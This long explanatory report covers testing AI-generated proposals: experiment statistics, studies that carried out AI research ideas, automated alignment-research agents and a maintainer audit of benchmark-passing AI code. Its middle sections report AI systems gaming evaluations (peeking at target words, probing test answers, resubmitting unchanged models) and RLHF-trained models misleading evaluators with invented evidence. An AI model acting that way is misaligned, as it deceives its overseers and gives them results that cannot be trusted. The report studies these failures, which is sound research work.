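# Testing AI-generated solutions in real use: pilots, audits, A/B tests and shared records of results

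## Testing an AI proposal where it will be used: terms and basic statistics

An AI proposal is anything an AI system puts forward for people to act on, such as a research idea, a change to a program, advice to a doctor or shopkeeper, or a new setting for an app. A language model can write one in seconds, but finding out whether it works still takes real users and often weeks. The testing methods are older than AI. Ronald Fisher laid the foundations of the controlled experiment in the 1920s for use in agriculture. Medical researchers adopted it to test drugs, governments have long run pilots of their own programs, and large web companies now run thousands of experiments a year. These methods apply to AI proposals with little change. However, they suit different questions, and people often mistake the answer to an easy question for the answer to a hard one.

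### One letter, four questions

In an invented example, a clinic writes to patients who are overdue for a blood-pressure check, and 10% of them book an appointment within a month. An AI system writes a shorter, friendlier version of the letter with the phone number at the top. The clinic has to decide whether to switch to the new version.

The practice manager reads the new letter and likes it. She has judged its plausibility, which is how good a proposal looks to a judge, human or AI, before anyone has tried it. This check takes little effort and can rule out some bad proposals, such as a letter with the wrong phone number. An audit is a stricter check, in which someone who did not produce the letters compares a sample of them with a stated standard. If the system writes a separate letter for each patient, an auditor might draw 300 and check each against the patient's record, looking for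 a wrong date or medical advice the clinic never gave. The audit establishes how often the letters are correct, but not how patients respond to them.

In a laboratory test, paid volunteers see both letters online and choose the one that would make them book, or a second AI system scores a few thousand drafts. Software teams call this offline evaluation. *Experimentation in Generative AI*, Akinci and Chiu's account of practice at Microsoft, recommends it as a cheap way to compare versions without exposing actual users to them. This also limits the test, because volunteers are not overdue patients and can say they would book without having to do it. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* (2026) separates verification (does the output meet the quality standard?) from validation (do real users respond as predicted?). Spotify reports that only about 12% of its A/B tests end in a positive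 result that it ships, though someone presumably thought each change was worth testing.

To find out whether the letter works in this clinic, the clinic needs local evidence, meaning results from the place, people and workflow in which it would use the letter. The usual first step is a pilot. The Cabinet Office's *Testing and piloting services* (2021) lists several things that British government calls pilots, including policy trials and proofs of concept. Here, a pilot means a time-limited, small-scale use of the proposal, run to decide whether to extend, change or stop it. It will show whether the mailing software garbles the names and whether reception can handle the calls. It can show that the letter raised bookings only if it includes a comparison group, meaning similar patients who don't get the new letter and so show what would have happened anyway. An A/B test is a randomised experiment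 in a live service, in which chance decides which users get the change and which form the comparison group.

The clinic also has to choose what to count. It wants to prevent strokes, but that effect would take years to show up, so it counts bookings within a month. Bookings are a proxy outcome, an easily measured stand-in for the result that matters. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020), the standard handbook on A/B testing, says that a test's main measure should be measurable within the test's duration and believed to drive the long-term goal. That belief can be wrong. A frightening letter, for example, may lead many patients to book appointments and then miss them. Tests therefore also use guardrail metrics, which are measures that must not get worse while the main one improves. The clinic could use missed appointments or complaints. Spotify reports that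 its teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments because some secondary measure, such as session length or crash rate, got worse.

Suppose the letter passes, and another clinic with older patients and a worse phone system wants to know whether it would work there. The first clinic's result is a reason to try it, but little more. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) divides this question into three parts: whether a finding holds at larger scale, at a later time, and in other contexts. The second part matters more for AI than for most things a clinic might buy, because the supplier may replace the underlying model next month. The guidance therefore recommends that evaluators record which model they tested and how people used it. Only further tests in other places and at other times can show whether the result holds more widely.

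The Generative AI Evaluation Playbook, which the Center for Global Development released in April 2026, also sorts tests into four levels, based on what they measure. The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* describes these levels as running from whether the model produces the desired responses, through the product and its users, to whether access to the product improves people's lives. The four questions about the letter instead sort tests by where the evidence comes from, which matters more to someone deciding whether to adopt something that worked for somebody else.

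### What the lottery adds

Suppose the clinic sends the old letter in October and the new one in November, and bookings rise from 10% to 13%. The new letter may have caused the rise, but a second phone line or a flu campaign that got people thinking about their health may also have caused it. A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changed between the two months. It supports a causal claim about the letter only if bookings would otherwise have stayed at 10%, and two months of data cannot show that.

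Data from a longer run of earlier months can improve the before-and-after comparison by revealing the trend and the seasonal pattern. A neighbouring clinic that kept the old letter helps more, because its November results show what happened that month without a new letter. Evaluators call the resulting calculation difference-in-differences. Both corrections still depend on the assumption that nothing else specific to this clinic happened when it changed the letter.

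Comparing patients who chose the new letter with patients who did not is worse. Kohavi and colleagues give the example of Microsoft Office 365, where users who see more error messages cancel less often. This happens because heavy users see more errors and are also less likely to cancel, not because errors make people stay.

If a computer instead chooses at random which letter each patient on the list gets, and both letters go out in the same week, the flu campaign and the new phone line reach both groups. Random assignment also balances, on average, the patients' ages, their distance from the clinic, how anxious they are, and anything nobody recorded. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, highlights that randomised trials account for unknown factors as well as known ones. Any difference in bookings can then come only from the letters or from chance.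 Unlike the effect of a flu campaign, the likely size of a chance difference can be calculated.

All this holds only if patients are assigned to the letters at random. Staff must not move a worried patient to the friendlier letter, and a patient who gets a second reminder must get the same version again. Counting the patients in each group catches many failures. *A dirty dozen* (Dmitriev et al., 2017), a catalogue of mistakes in reading such tests, includes the ratio of users in the two groups among the measures of data quality. If each patient was supposed to have an equal chance of getting either letter, groups of 15,000 and 14,300 are very unlikely to arise by chance, and the clinic should find the fault before it looks at bookings.

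What one group receives must also not affect the other group's results. This can be a problem for the clinic because it has a fixed number of appointments. If patients with the new letter ring first and take the slots, the others find the diary full, and the test shows a gain although the clinic sees no more people than before. One solution is to randomise whole clinics, which evaluators call a cluster trial. This design usually needs many more patients for the same precision, since patients of one clinic tend to resemble each other.

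### Confidence intervals

Suppose a regional network sends each letter to 15,000 patients, since a single clinic would have too few. Of the patients who get the old letter, 1,500 (10%) book, and of those who get the new one, 1,650 (11%) do, a difference of one percentage point. Assigning the letters at random again would have given a slightly different figure, and the standard error measures how different it would typically be. For two groups of n people and a booking rate near p, the standard error is about √(2p(1−p)/n), or 0.35 percentage points here.

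The 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at that level, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.3 to 1.7 points. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. The result is "statistically significant at the 5% level", which means only that the interval excludes zero. The interval is more useful than the significance label because it shows a manager that the gain might be as small as 0.3 points, and she can then consider whether she would still want it.

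With 500 letters of each kind and the same two rates, the interval runs from −2.8 to +4.8 points. The data are compatible with a letter that reduces bookings and with one that raises them by nearly half, so the test is largely inconclusive, although people often report such a result as "no effect".

If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen letters and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 150 bad letters in a mailing of 15,000.

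A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for bookings that reception forgot to log or for differences between this network and another. Even a narrow interval can therefore be centred on a number that is wrong for the clinic using it.

### Power and sample size

Power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Testers usually aim for 80% power and use a 5% significance level, counting extreme results in either direction. A rule for how many people the test needs follows from those two choices.

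To count as significant, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. The observed difference scatters around the true one, δ, and to land above the bar 80% of the time δ has to sit a further 0.84 standard errors above it. So δ must be about 2.8 standard errors. Put in the formula for the standard error, square both sides, and solve for the number in each group:

n ≈ 16 p(1−p) / δ²

where p is the average of the two rates and δ is the difference to detect, both as fractions. The exact multiplier is nearer 15.7. Lehr (1992), in *SIXTEEN S-SQUARED OVER D-SQUARED*, published the rule for statisticians who needed a rough answer in a meeting without a computer, and Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) describe it as widely adopted in academia and industry. For outcomes that are amounts, such as minutes or money, the variance takes the place of p(1−p).

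For a rise from 10% to 11%, p is 0.105 and δ is 0.01. That gives 16 × 0.105 × 0.895 / 0.0001, or about 15,000 people per group and 30,000 in all. The size of the difference dominates everything else in the sum:

| Bookings rise from 10% to | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 16% | 500 |
| 12% | 3,900 |
| 11% | 15,000 |
| 10.5% | 59,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many people. A single clinic with a thousand overdue patients can therefore detect a large improvement from the new letter, but is very unlikely to detect a modest one, and most rewritten letters would bring a modest improvement at best.

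Lehr cautions that the rule is rough and holds only for 80% power at the 5% level. For 90% power, the 16 becomes 21, and the example needs nearly 20,000 per group. The *Magenta Book* advises more power where missing a real effect would be more serious, for instance where a programme is expensive or hard to reverse.

Small tests also tend to exaggerate the gains they detect. With 500 people per group and a true gain of one point, the power is about 8%. A result in the letter's favour is significant only if the measured gain is at least nearly four points, about four times the true gain. The *Magenta Book* also warns that small samples risk false positives. A useless letter is equally likely to produce a significant result in a 5% test at any sample size, but small tests detect fewer real effects, so false positives make up a larger share of their significant results.

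Before sending the first letter, the clinic decides the smallest gain worth detecting, calculates the sample size n needed to detect it, and commits to stopping when it reaches n. Checking the results every morning and stopping on the first significant day would push the false positive rate well above 5%, because each check is another chance for a random difference to look significant.

### Silent running and staged release

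A full test puts 15,000 people in front of something new. Two cheaper steps come before it.

In silent running, also called a silent trial or shadow mode, the system works on live data alongside current practice, but nobody acts on its output. For example, it might draft letters each night from a clinic's real list of overdue patients. Staff read the drafts, but the clinic still sends its old letters. Hospitals often use this method to test software that makes predictions. *STEP* (2026), which covers silent trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) notes that terms and reporting vary widely and that there is no formal guidance.

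Silent running is good for finding faults that old data hide. *DEPLOYR* (2023), a framework for running models inside medical records, gives the example of a test set built with information that nobody has at the time of use. The clinic could make this mistake by testing its system on last year's patients who never booked, because on the day it posts the letters it cannot know which patients won't book. Silent running also turns up blank fields and patients who have died since the list was made. It can measure the accuracy of a prediction, because the clinic can wait and see what happens. But it cannot measure whether a letter works, because no patient reads the letter in a silent trial.

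In a staged release, the clinic first sends the new letter to 1% or 5% of the list and monitors the guardrail metrics. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited rollouts with stopping criteria fixed beforehand. For example, the clinic might decide to stop if more than five of the first 500 recipients call to say the letter is wrong about them.

In *SQR*, Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) advise using the early stages of a release purely to protect against damage and moving on once the risk looks small. They describe teams at LinkedIn that instead held a change at 5% of users and waited for a significant result. Such a small group gives a less precise result because, with a share q of the users on the new version, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(q(1−q)). This is lowest at an even split and about five times higher at 5%.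 On a list of 30,000, the even split measures the effect of the letter to within 0.7 points either way, and the 5% release to within 1.6, which is too imprecise to detect a one-point gain. Waiting can also expose users to more harm. A harmful change that reaches 10% of users for two weeks affects more user-days than one that reaches half of them for two days, and Xu and colleagues point out that the shorter, larger test may be the one that detects the harm.

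They would then keep the even split for at least a week, to cover weekdays and weekends and include infrequent visitors. For a posted letter, the natural period is the month patients have to book. After that, everyone gets the better version, though sometimes a small group, perhaps 5%, stays on the old one for a month or more. The clinic would keep such a group if it suspected that a friendly letter works mainly the first time a patient sees it.

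## AI research ideas before and after they were carried out

Supervisors and funders often have to decide from a few pages whether an untested idea justifies months of work. AI ideas do well in this kind of review. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, a group at Stanford recruited more than 100 specialists in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Some wrote ideas, and others reviewed a mix of these and ideas from a language model without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas but slightly less feasible.

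Those ratings measured plausibility. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then paid researchers to carry out ideas from the same pool.

### Blind execution

Forty-three researchers completed a project. Each chose preferred topics from a list of seven, which included coding, factuality and social bias, and then received a random idea from their chosen topics without its author's name. Twenty-four got an AI-generated idea and 19 got a human-written one. Choosing topics kept the researchers within their expertise, and random assignment stopped them from picking the ideas they liked best.

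The participants had three months to carry out the ideas, and spent 103 hours on average building the method, running the experiments and writing a short paper. Si and colleagues paid them $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, and let them keep and publish the project. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, read the papers and code and wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project.

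This design fails if the people carrying out the ideas repair bad ones or botch good ones. The rules therefore banned substantial changes to the proposed method but allowed changes to experimental details, such as the dataset, and the organisers checked every request. Human ideas needed 2.9 such changes on average and AI ideas 3.1. Reviewers also scored how faithfully each project followed its original idea (6.5 out of 10 for human ideas, 6.4 for AI ideas) and the quality of the code, where the two groups tied. The time spent was less even, averaging 113 hours for human ideas and 94 for AI ideas. Si and colleagues attribute this difference to the small sample, but the AI ideas might have done better with another 19 hours of work each.

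### What the scores support

Reviewers scored the ideas from 1 to 10 before and after execution, using closely matched forms. The two groups of reviewers had similar backgrounds, and some people were in both. The first group predicted how effective each method would be, and the second rated its effectiveness after seeing the results.

| Measure | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
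|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

After the ideas were carried out, scores for AI ideas fell more than scores for human ideas on all four measures. Each difference is statistically significant, even after correcting for testing four measures at once. On effectiveness, AI ideas lost 1.88 points and human ideas lost 0.05.

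The evidence that human ideas ended up ahead is weak. Their final lead on effectiveness is 0.66 points, and whether it is statistically significant depends on whether the analysis counts reviews or ideas. If each of the 181 reviews is a separate data point, human ideas score significantly higher on everything except novelty. But reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about human ideas, and when each idea counts once, no final difference is significant. The published p-value for effectiveness implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to +1.7 points for the human lead. With 43 ideas and a standard error of about half a point, the study had 80% power only for a true difference of about 1.4 points or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller advantage on either side. Si and colleagues state that they cannot confirm their pre-registered hypothesis about the final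 scores.

With the same 43 ideas, AI and human ideas differ much more clearly in how far their scores fell after execution than in their final scores. A simple reason is that the difference in falls includes the AI ideas' initial lead. On effectiveness, AI ideas started 1.17 points ahead and finished 0.66 behind, so their scores fell 1.83 points more than those of human ideas. Si and colleagues attribute the clearer result to the fact that looking at changes removes the large differences in quality between ideas. This cannot account for most of it, because they also found that scores before and after execution mostly correlate weakly, and subtracting a weakly related number removes very little variation. The significant finding therefore largely shows that the first set of reviewers overrated AI ideas relative to human ones, and does not establish that the human ideas were better.

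Sixty-six people started projects and 43 finished. According to Si and colleagues, only one project ended because of the idea itself, which was too vague to carry out, and everyone else left for personal reasons. It is hard to be sure of this, because someone whose method clearly isn't working may quit and cite other commitments. If that happened more often in one group, the finished projects would make that group look better than it was.

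The scope was also narrow, as all the ideas concerned NLP, specifically new ways of prompting language models, because these need little time and computing power. The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024 and has since replaced several times. It is an open question whether the gap has closed with newer models. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine more recent models the titles and abstracts of the earlier work behind 11,683 published papers and asked each model for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were attempts to connect separate strands of work, compared with 12% of the ideas in the published papers. However, the human ideas had already been carried out and had passed peer review, while the AI ideas were first drafts that nobody carried out.

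### Why judged quality runs high

Part of the explanation is that reviewers of a proposal have to guess at what carrying out the idea would reveal, as several of the early reviewers said. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that it might not work at all. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the ideas worked. One marked down an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" because it hardly improved on prompting the model to be empathetic. These reviewers also noticed missing comparisons, unusual metrics and high computing costs, which the early reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

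Some proposals were too ambitious to complete in three months. One AI idea, on role-play prompts in different cultures, included a study with native speakers of several languages, and a reviewer of the proposal said that study could be a major contribution. The researcher assigned to carry it out replaced the native speakers with an AI judge to save time and money, and a reviewer of the finished project criticized the replacement. Researchers made this kind of change to six AI ideas and no human ones. Removing those six does not change the result, so unrealistic proposals account for only a small part of the gap.

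Chance also inflates the scores of whichever ideas someone selects. Suppose that ideas score 5 on average and that the scores have a reliability of 0.3, meaning that 30% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between ideas. The rest comes from which reviewers happened to read them. The best estimate of an idea's real worth is then:

expected worth = average + reliability × (score − average)

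For an idea scored 8, this gives 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.9. Statisticians call this drop regression to the mean. Most ideas with very high scores owed them partly to merit and partly to luck, and the luck does not carry over when the ideas are tested.

The problem gets worse when ideas are easy to generate. If an AI system writes 100 ideas whose scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 1.2, the highest score will be about 8, because the top of 100 draws from a bell curve usually lies around 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The expected true value of that top-scoring idea is only 5.9. The best of the 100 ideas has a true value of about 6.6, but the scores can't reliably identify it. This is the winner's curse, a form of regression to the mean in which the best-looking result among many tends to overstate the true effect.

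Averaging four independent reviews raises reliability to 0.63, and the expected quality of an idea that averages 8 is then 6.9. But averaging only cancels errors that differ between reviewers. If all four overrate an idea because it promises native speakers, their average will overrate it too.

Regression to the mean doesn't explain the fall in the Stanford averages, since the organisers drew ideas at random instead of picking those with high scores, and good and bad luck should roughly cancel across 24 ideas. Regression does matter for a laboratory that uses review scores to choose which ideas to run. The weak correlations between scores before and after execution suggest that review scores would be a poor guide for that choice. For AI ideas, excitement scores before execution even had a moderately negative correlation with those after it.

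### Training on approval

AI ideas may also read well because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. This rewards whatever raters approve of, even when it is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of Anthropic's preference data. The analysis found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training towards such preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness.

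In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people who check a model's work. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had answered a question about a long text correctly, and ten students had ten minutes to do the same for a short program, which they could run and test. After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the answers and 14 points more of the programs, but the share that was correct barely rose. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% on the reading task, and the equivalent rate on the programming task rose by 18 points. Some of the trained models' arguments cited invented evidence, and some of their programs were harder to read and failed only on cases the evaluators did not think to test.

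This would be the most direct evidence for the mechanism, but it is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to game. They fixed the problems in one of the three experiments, reran it and did not find the effect. The other two have not been cleanly replicated or refuted. The critics still accept the general claim that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

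No study in this literature has tested whether training models for human approval makes their research ideas in particular look better than they are. That effect would fit the Stanford results, but so would a model imitating the style of the many successful proposals in its training data.

### Systems that run their own ideas

If reading ideas is a poor way to select them, researchers could try running all of them instead. That is impossible when each idea takes a person a hundred hours to carry out, but machine learning experiments are programs, so a computer can do much of the work. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system in which a language model proposes a batch of ideas, writes the code for each, and receives the measured results. All the ideas in the first round are new. In each later round, some are variations on ideas that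 beat the starting point, and others must differ from what the model has already tried.

The system worked on two problems. The first was to improve the final stage of training for a small model that solves mathematics problems. The standard method reached 48.0% accuracy, and after ten rounds the best idea reached 69.4%. The second was to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The search cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7.

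Even here, the typical idea was poor. On the mathematics problem, the ideas for new algorithms averaged between 44.5% and 46.5%, depending on the model, which is worse than making no change. The gains came from discarding nearly all the ideas, which a system can do only if it has results to sort them by.

The 69.4% score probably overstates the idea somewhat, because it is the highest of 500 results from one model and the system scored them on the same data that guided the search. Luck can't plausibly explain a rise of 21 points, but it could easily explain the 0.6-point lead over the best student in a Stanford course who had worked on the same problem. People are still far ahead on training speed, with a record of 2.1 minutes.

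Si, Yang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, using the measured results as the reward for the model that writes the ideas. The model's average idea improved, from 25% to 34% accuracy on the mathematics problem (counting failed runs as zero), but its best ideas did not, so the method would be of little use to a research group that needs one breakthrough. On the training-speed problem, the model learned to propose safe ideas, and by the end 119 of the 128 ideas in a batch were one of the same two simple changes.

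Carrying out ideas also gives models an evaluation to exploit. During development, models repeatedly changed the small language model in ways that let it see the words it was supposed to predict, so the team had to lock down the evaluation. The team did not check whether the winning ideas work on larger models or other data.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied the same approach to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. This problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, stands in for the future problem of supervising AI systems more capable than people. The score is the share of the performance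 gap recovered, where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this. One trick was to train with many random seeds and build on the luckiest. Another was to change the answer to a single test question and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified such entries, but even without cheating, a search with unlimited submissions gradually overfits to the test.

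A better test uses data that played no part in the search. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method from the original task, judging chat replies, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and worsened performance on code.

The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The announcement describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, the method tested had scored 0.78 on the original task, while the winner had scored 0.97. The best small-scale method may therefore never have had a production trial. Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute the result to the signal the method needs from the base model being too weak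 in the production data, and suspect that a better way of extracting it might have worked. One trial of one method cannot settle whether such methods transfer, but it does show that a high score on small models is not enough.

The follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The safeguards were stricter this time. The agents never saw the test questions, a monitor read their code before it ran, and one benchmark for each problem stayed hidden from them. The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The selected methods also kept their benefit on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, which are still small by commercial standards.

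Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method scored higher on all seven problems the researchers worked on. The comparison is lopsided because the researchers submitted one proposal without seeing any results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 tested methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that taking the maximum biases this figure upwards. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved the safety score and left the model's general abilities intact, which suggests that researchers who had published on these problems could not reliably tell in advance what would work either.

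The monitors detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, exploiting the winner's curse.

### Tests on production-scale models

The August study also included an experiment on a commercial-scale model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 search directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. This was therefore not a second attempt to transfer methods that had worked on small models to a large one. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

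This result is much more encouraging than the one on Sonnet 4, and it suggests that searching on the model one wants to improve may work better than transferring a method from a small model. The 65% is again the best of many attempts, measured on the same audit that guided the search. Anthropic calls the winning data, a little over 2,000 examples, roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that procedure also has to address problems outside these ten, such as political bias. The researchers did not test whether the improvement lasts through further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

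The Sonnet 4 trial is the only test these studies report of using methods found in small settings in production training, and it found no detectable gain.

All of these systems also depend on a trustworthy score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research has no such score, because it involves vague questions whose answers even careful people struggle to judge. An automated programme could then produce compelling-looking work with errors that neither the researchers nor the AI systems notice. For that kind of research, people would again have to judge ideas by how they read.

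## AI-written code that passed its tests: an audit by project maintainers

Code should be easier to judge than a research idea, because a computer can run it and check the result. Developers of AI coding agents, which edit a program's files and run commands on their own, rely on this to compare systems. SWE-bench Verified, long the best-known benchmark for such agents, has 500 reported problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets each report with the code as it stood at the time, and writes a change. The change passes if it satisfies the automated tests that came with the original human fix. By late 2025, the best agents on the public SWE-bench leaderboard solved more than 70% of the problems, up from under 2% about two years earlier. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites this rise to support its claim that agents can replace human reviewers.

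The maintainers of a software project, the developers responsible for it, read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the main version. They may reject a change even if it passes the tests. METR, a research organisation that had earlier timed developers working with and without AI, studied how many passing AI-written changes maintainers would merge. It published the results in *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.

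### How METR ran the review

METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one from pytest (a testing tool). Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models, the oldest an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main analysis uses the 265 changes that passed the tests.

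The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally do. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the change was to being acceptable. METR did not tell them who or what had written each change, and it deleted debugging files the agents had left behind. METR concedes that the maintainers could sometimes have guessed the author from the style.

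Several models had attempted each problem, so the maintainers saw the same problems repeatedly. METR therefore sent out the changes in waves, with no problem appearing twice in a wave, and found no sign that verdicts became harsher or more lenient in later waves.

### The human baseline

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers disagree about details, and these reviewers were looking at old code without their usual tools. Even a perfect agent therefore could not be expected to score 100% in this review.

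METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept a model's changes on 34% of problems, the model reaches 50% of the human standard (34/68). METR counts changes that failed the tests as rejected, so this percentage covers all the problems a model attempted.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 30 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 57.6% of problems and that the maintainers accepted their changes on about 22.7%, or 33.4% after dividing by 0.68. The maintainers thus accepted about 39% of the changes that passed, which is 58% of the human standard. METR's summary is that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes even after the adjustment, slightly more than the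 42% that these averages imply.

METR calculated its interval as if the 68% were exact, but that figure comes from only 47 changes and has a 95% interval of about 54% to 80%. The gap would be about 16 points at 54% and 29 points at 80%. The gap is therefore real for these maintainers, but its size is less certain than the published interval shows.

Four people are also a small sample of maintainers. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so nobody can tell whether agents write worse code for pytest or its maintainer is stricter.

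### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers sorted their objections into three main groups. Some changes had poor code quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project. In the most serious cases, the change did not fix the reported problem, even though it had passed the tests.

The mix of failures varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also drew more complaints that the core function did not work. With Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from failed tests to poor code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

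To check whether the maintainers were rejecting good work over finishing touches, METR also counted a change as successful if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard. The AI scores were still roughly half of what the tests indicated.

Some of these objections could become tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) takes requirements that maintainers raised in past reviews, such as compatibility with existing code, and tests them separately from the requested function. Many AI repairs passed the functional tests but failed the tests based on past reviews.

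### METR's caveats and newer evidence

The agents had one attempt, without reviewer comments. The human changes were finished versions, usually written with feedback along the way. METR therefore does not claim that agents are unable to satisfy maintainers, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The result applies most directly to a team that wants to merge an agent's first draft unread. A team that sends drafts back with comments should do better, but METR did not measure how much.

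The maintainers also lacked continuous integration, the automated checks that normally run on every proposed change. This affected human and AI changes alike, so comparing the agents with the human baseline should correct for much of the effect. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. But maintainers might have accepted some old human changes because they recognised them, which would raise the baseline and make the agents look worse.

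METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests is more doubtful. In a side check of 27 problems, METR found one where the tests had rejected a valid change. Its correction for such cases barely changed its results, but it is based on that one case. However, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. Some of the failed AI changes may therefore have been acceptable, and the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

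There is little evidence that the gap is widening. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers, but the standard error is 5.5 points, so the 95% interval includes zero. When METR kept only the models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1.

All five models are now old. Joel Becker, a researcher at METR, expects progress to close even a tenfold performance gap quickly, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. No one appears to have published a repeat of the blind review with newer models. The closest work is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and set the conditions for merging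 a solution. Tests and a language model then check solutions against those conditions, so no maintainer reads them.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks. One task required sending every warning message through a new function, but the model sent only the first line of longer messages through it and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, but a later change to the function would have applied only to the first line of those messages. By October, the best score on a revised version was 54.6, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main*, which copies Cognition's table. Newer models evidently do better by this standard. But Cognition chose hard tasks, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the benchmark "Not enough info", so the scores can't be used to estimate how many everyday changes a maintainer would accept.

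Generated code has sometimes passed a check without doing the task. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a study in which Northwestern University researchers gave agents 112 real security bugs to fix. With Claude Opus 4.7, a third of the repairs that stopped the program from crashing failed the tests that maintainers had written for the real fix.

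### Why merged changes are not an audit

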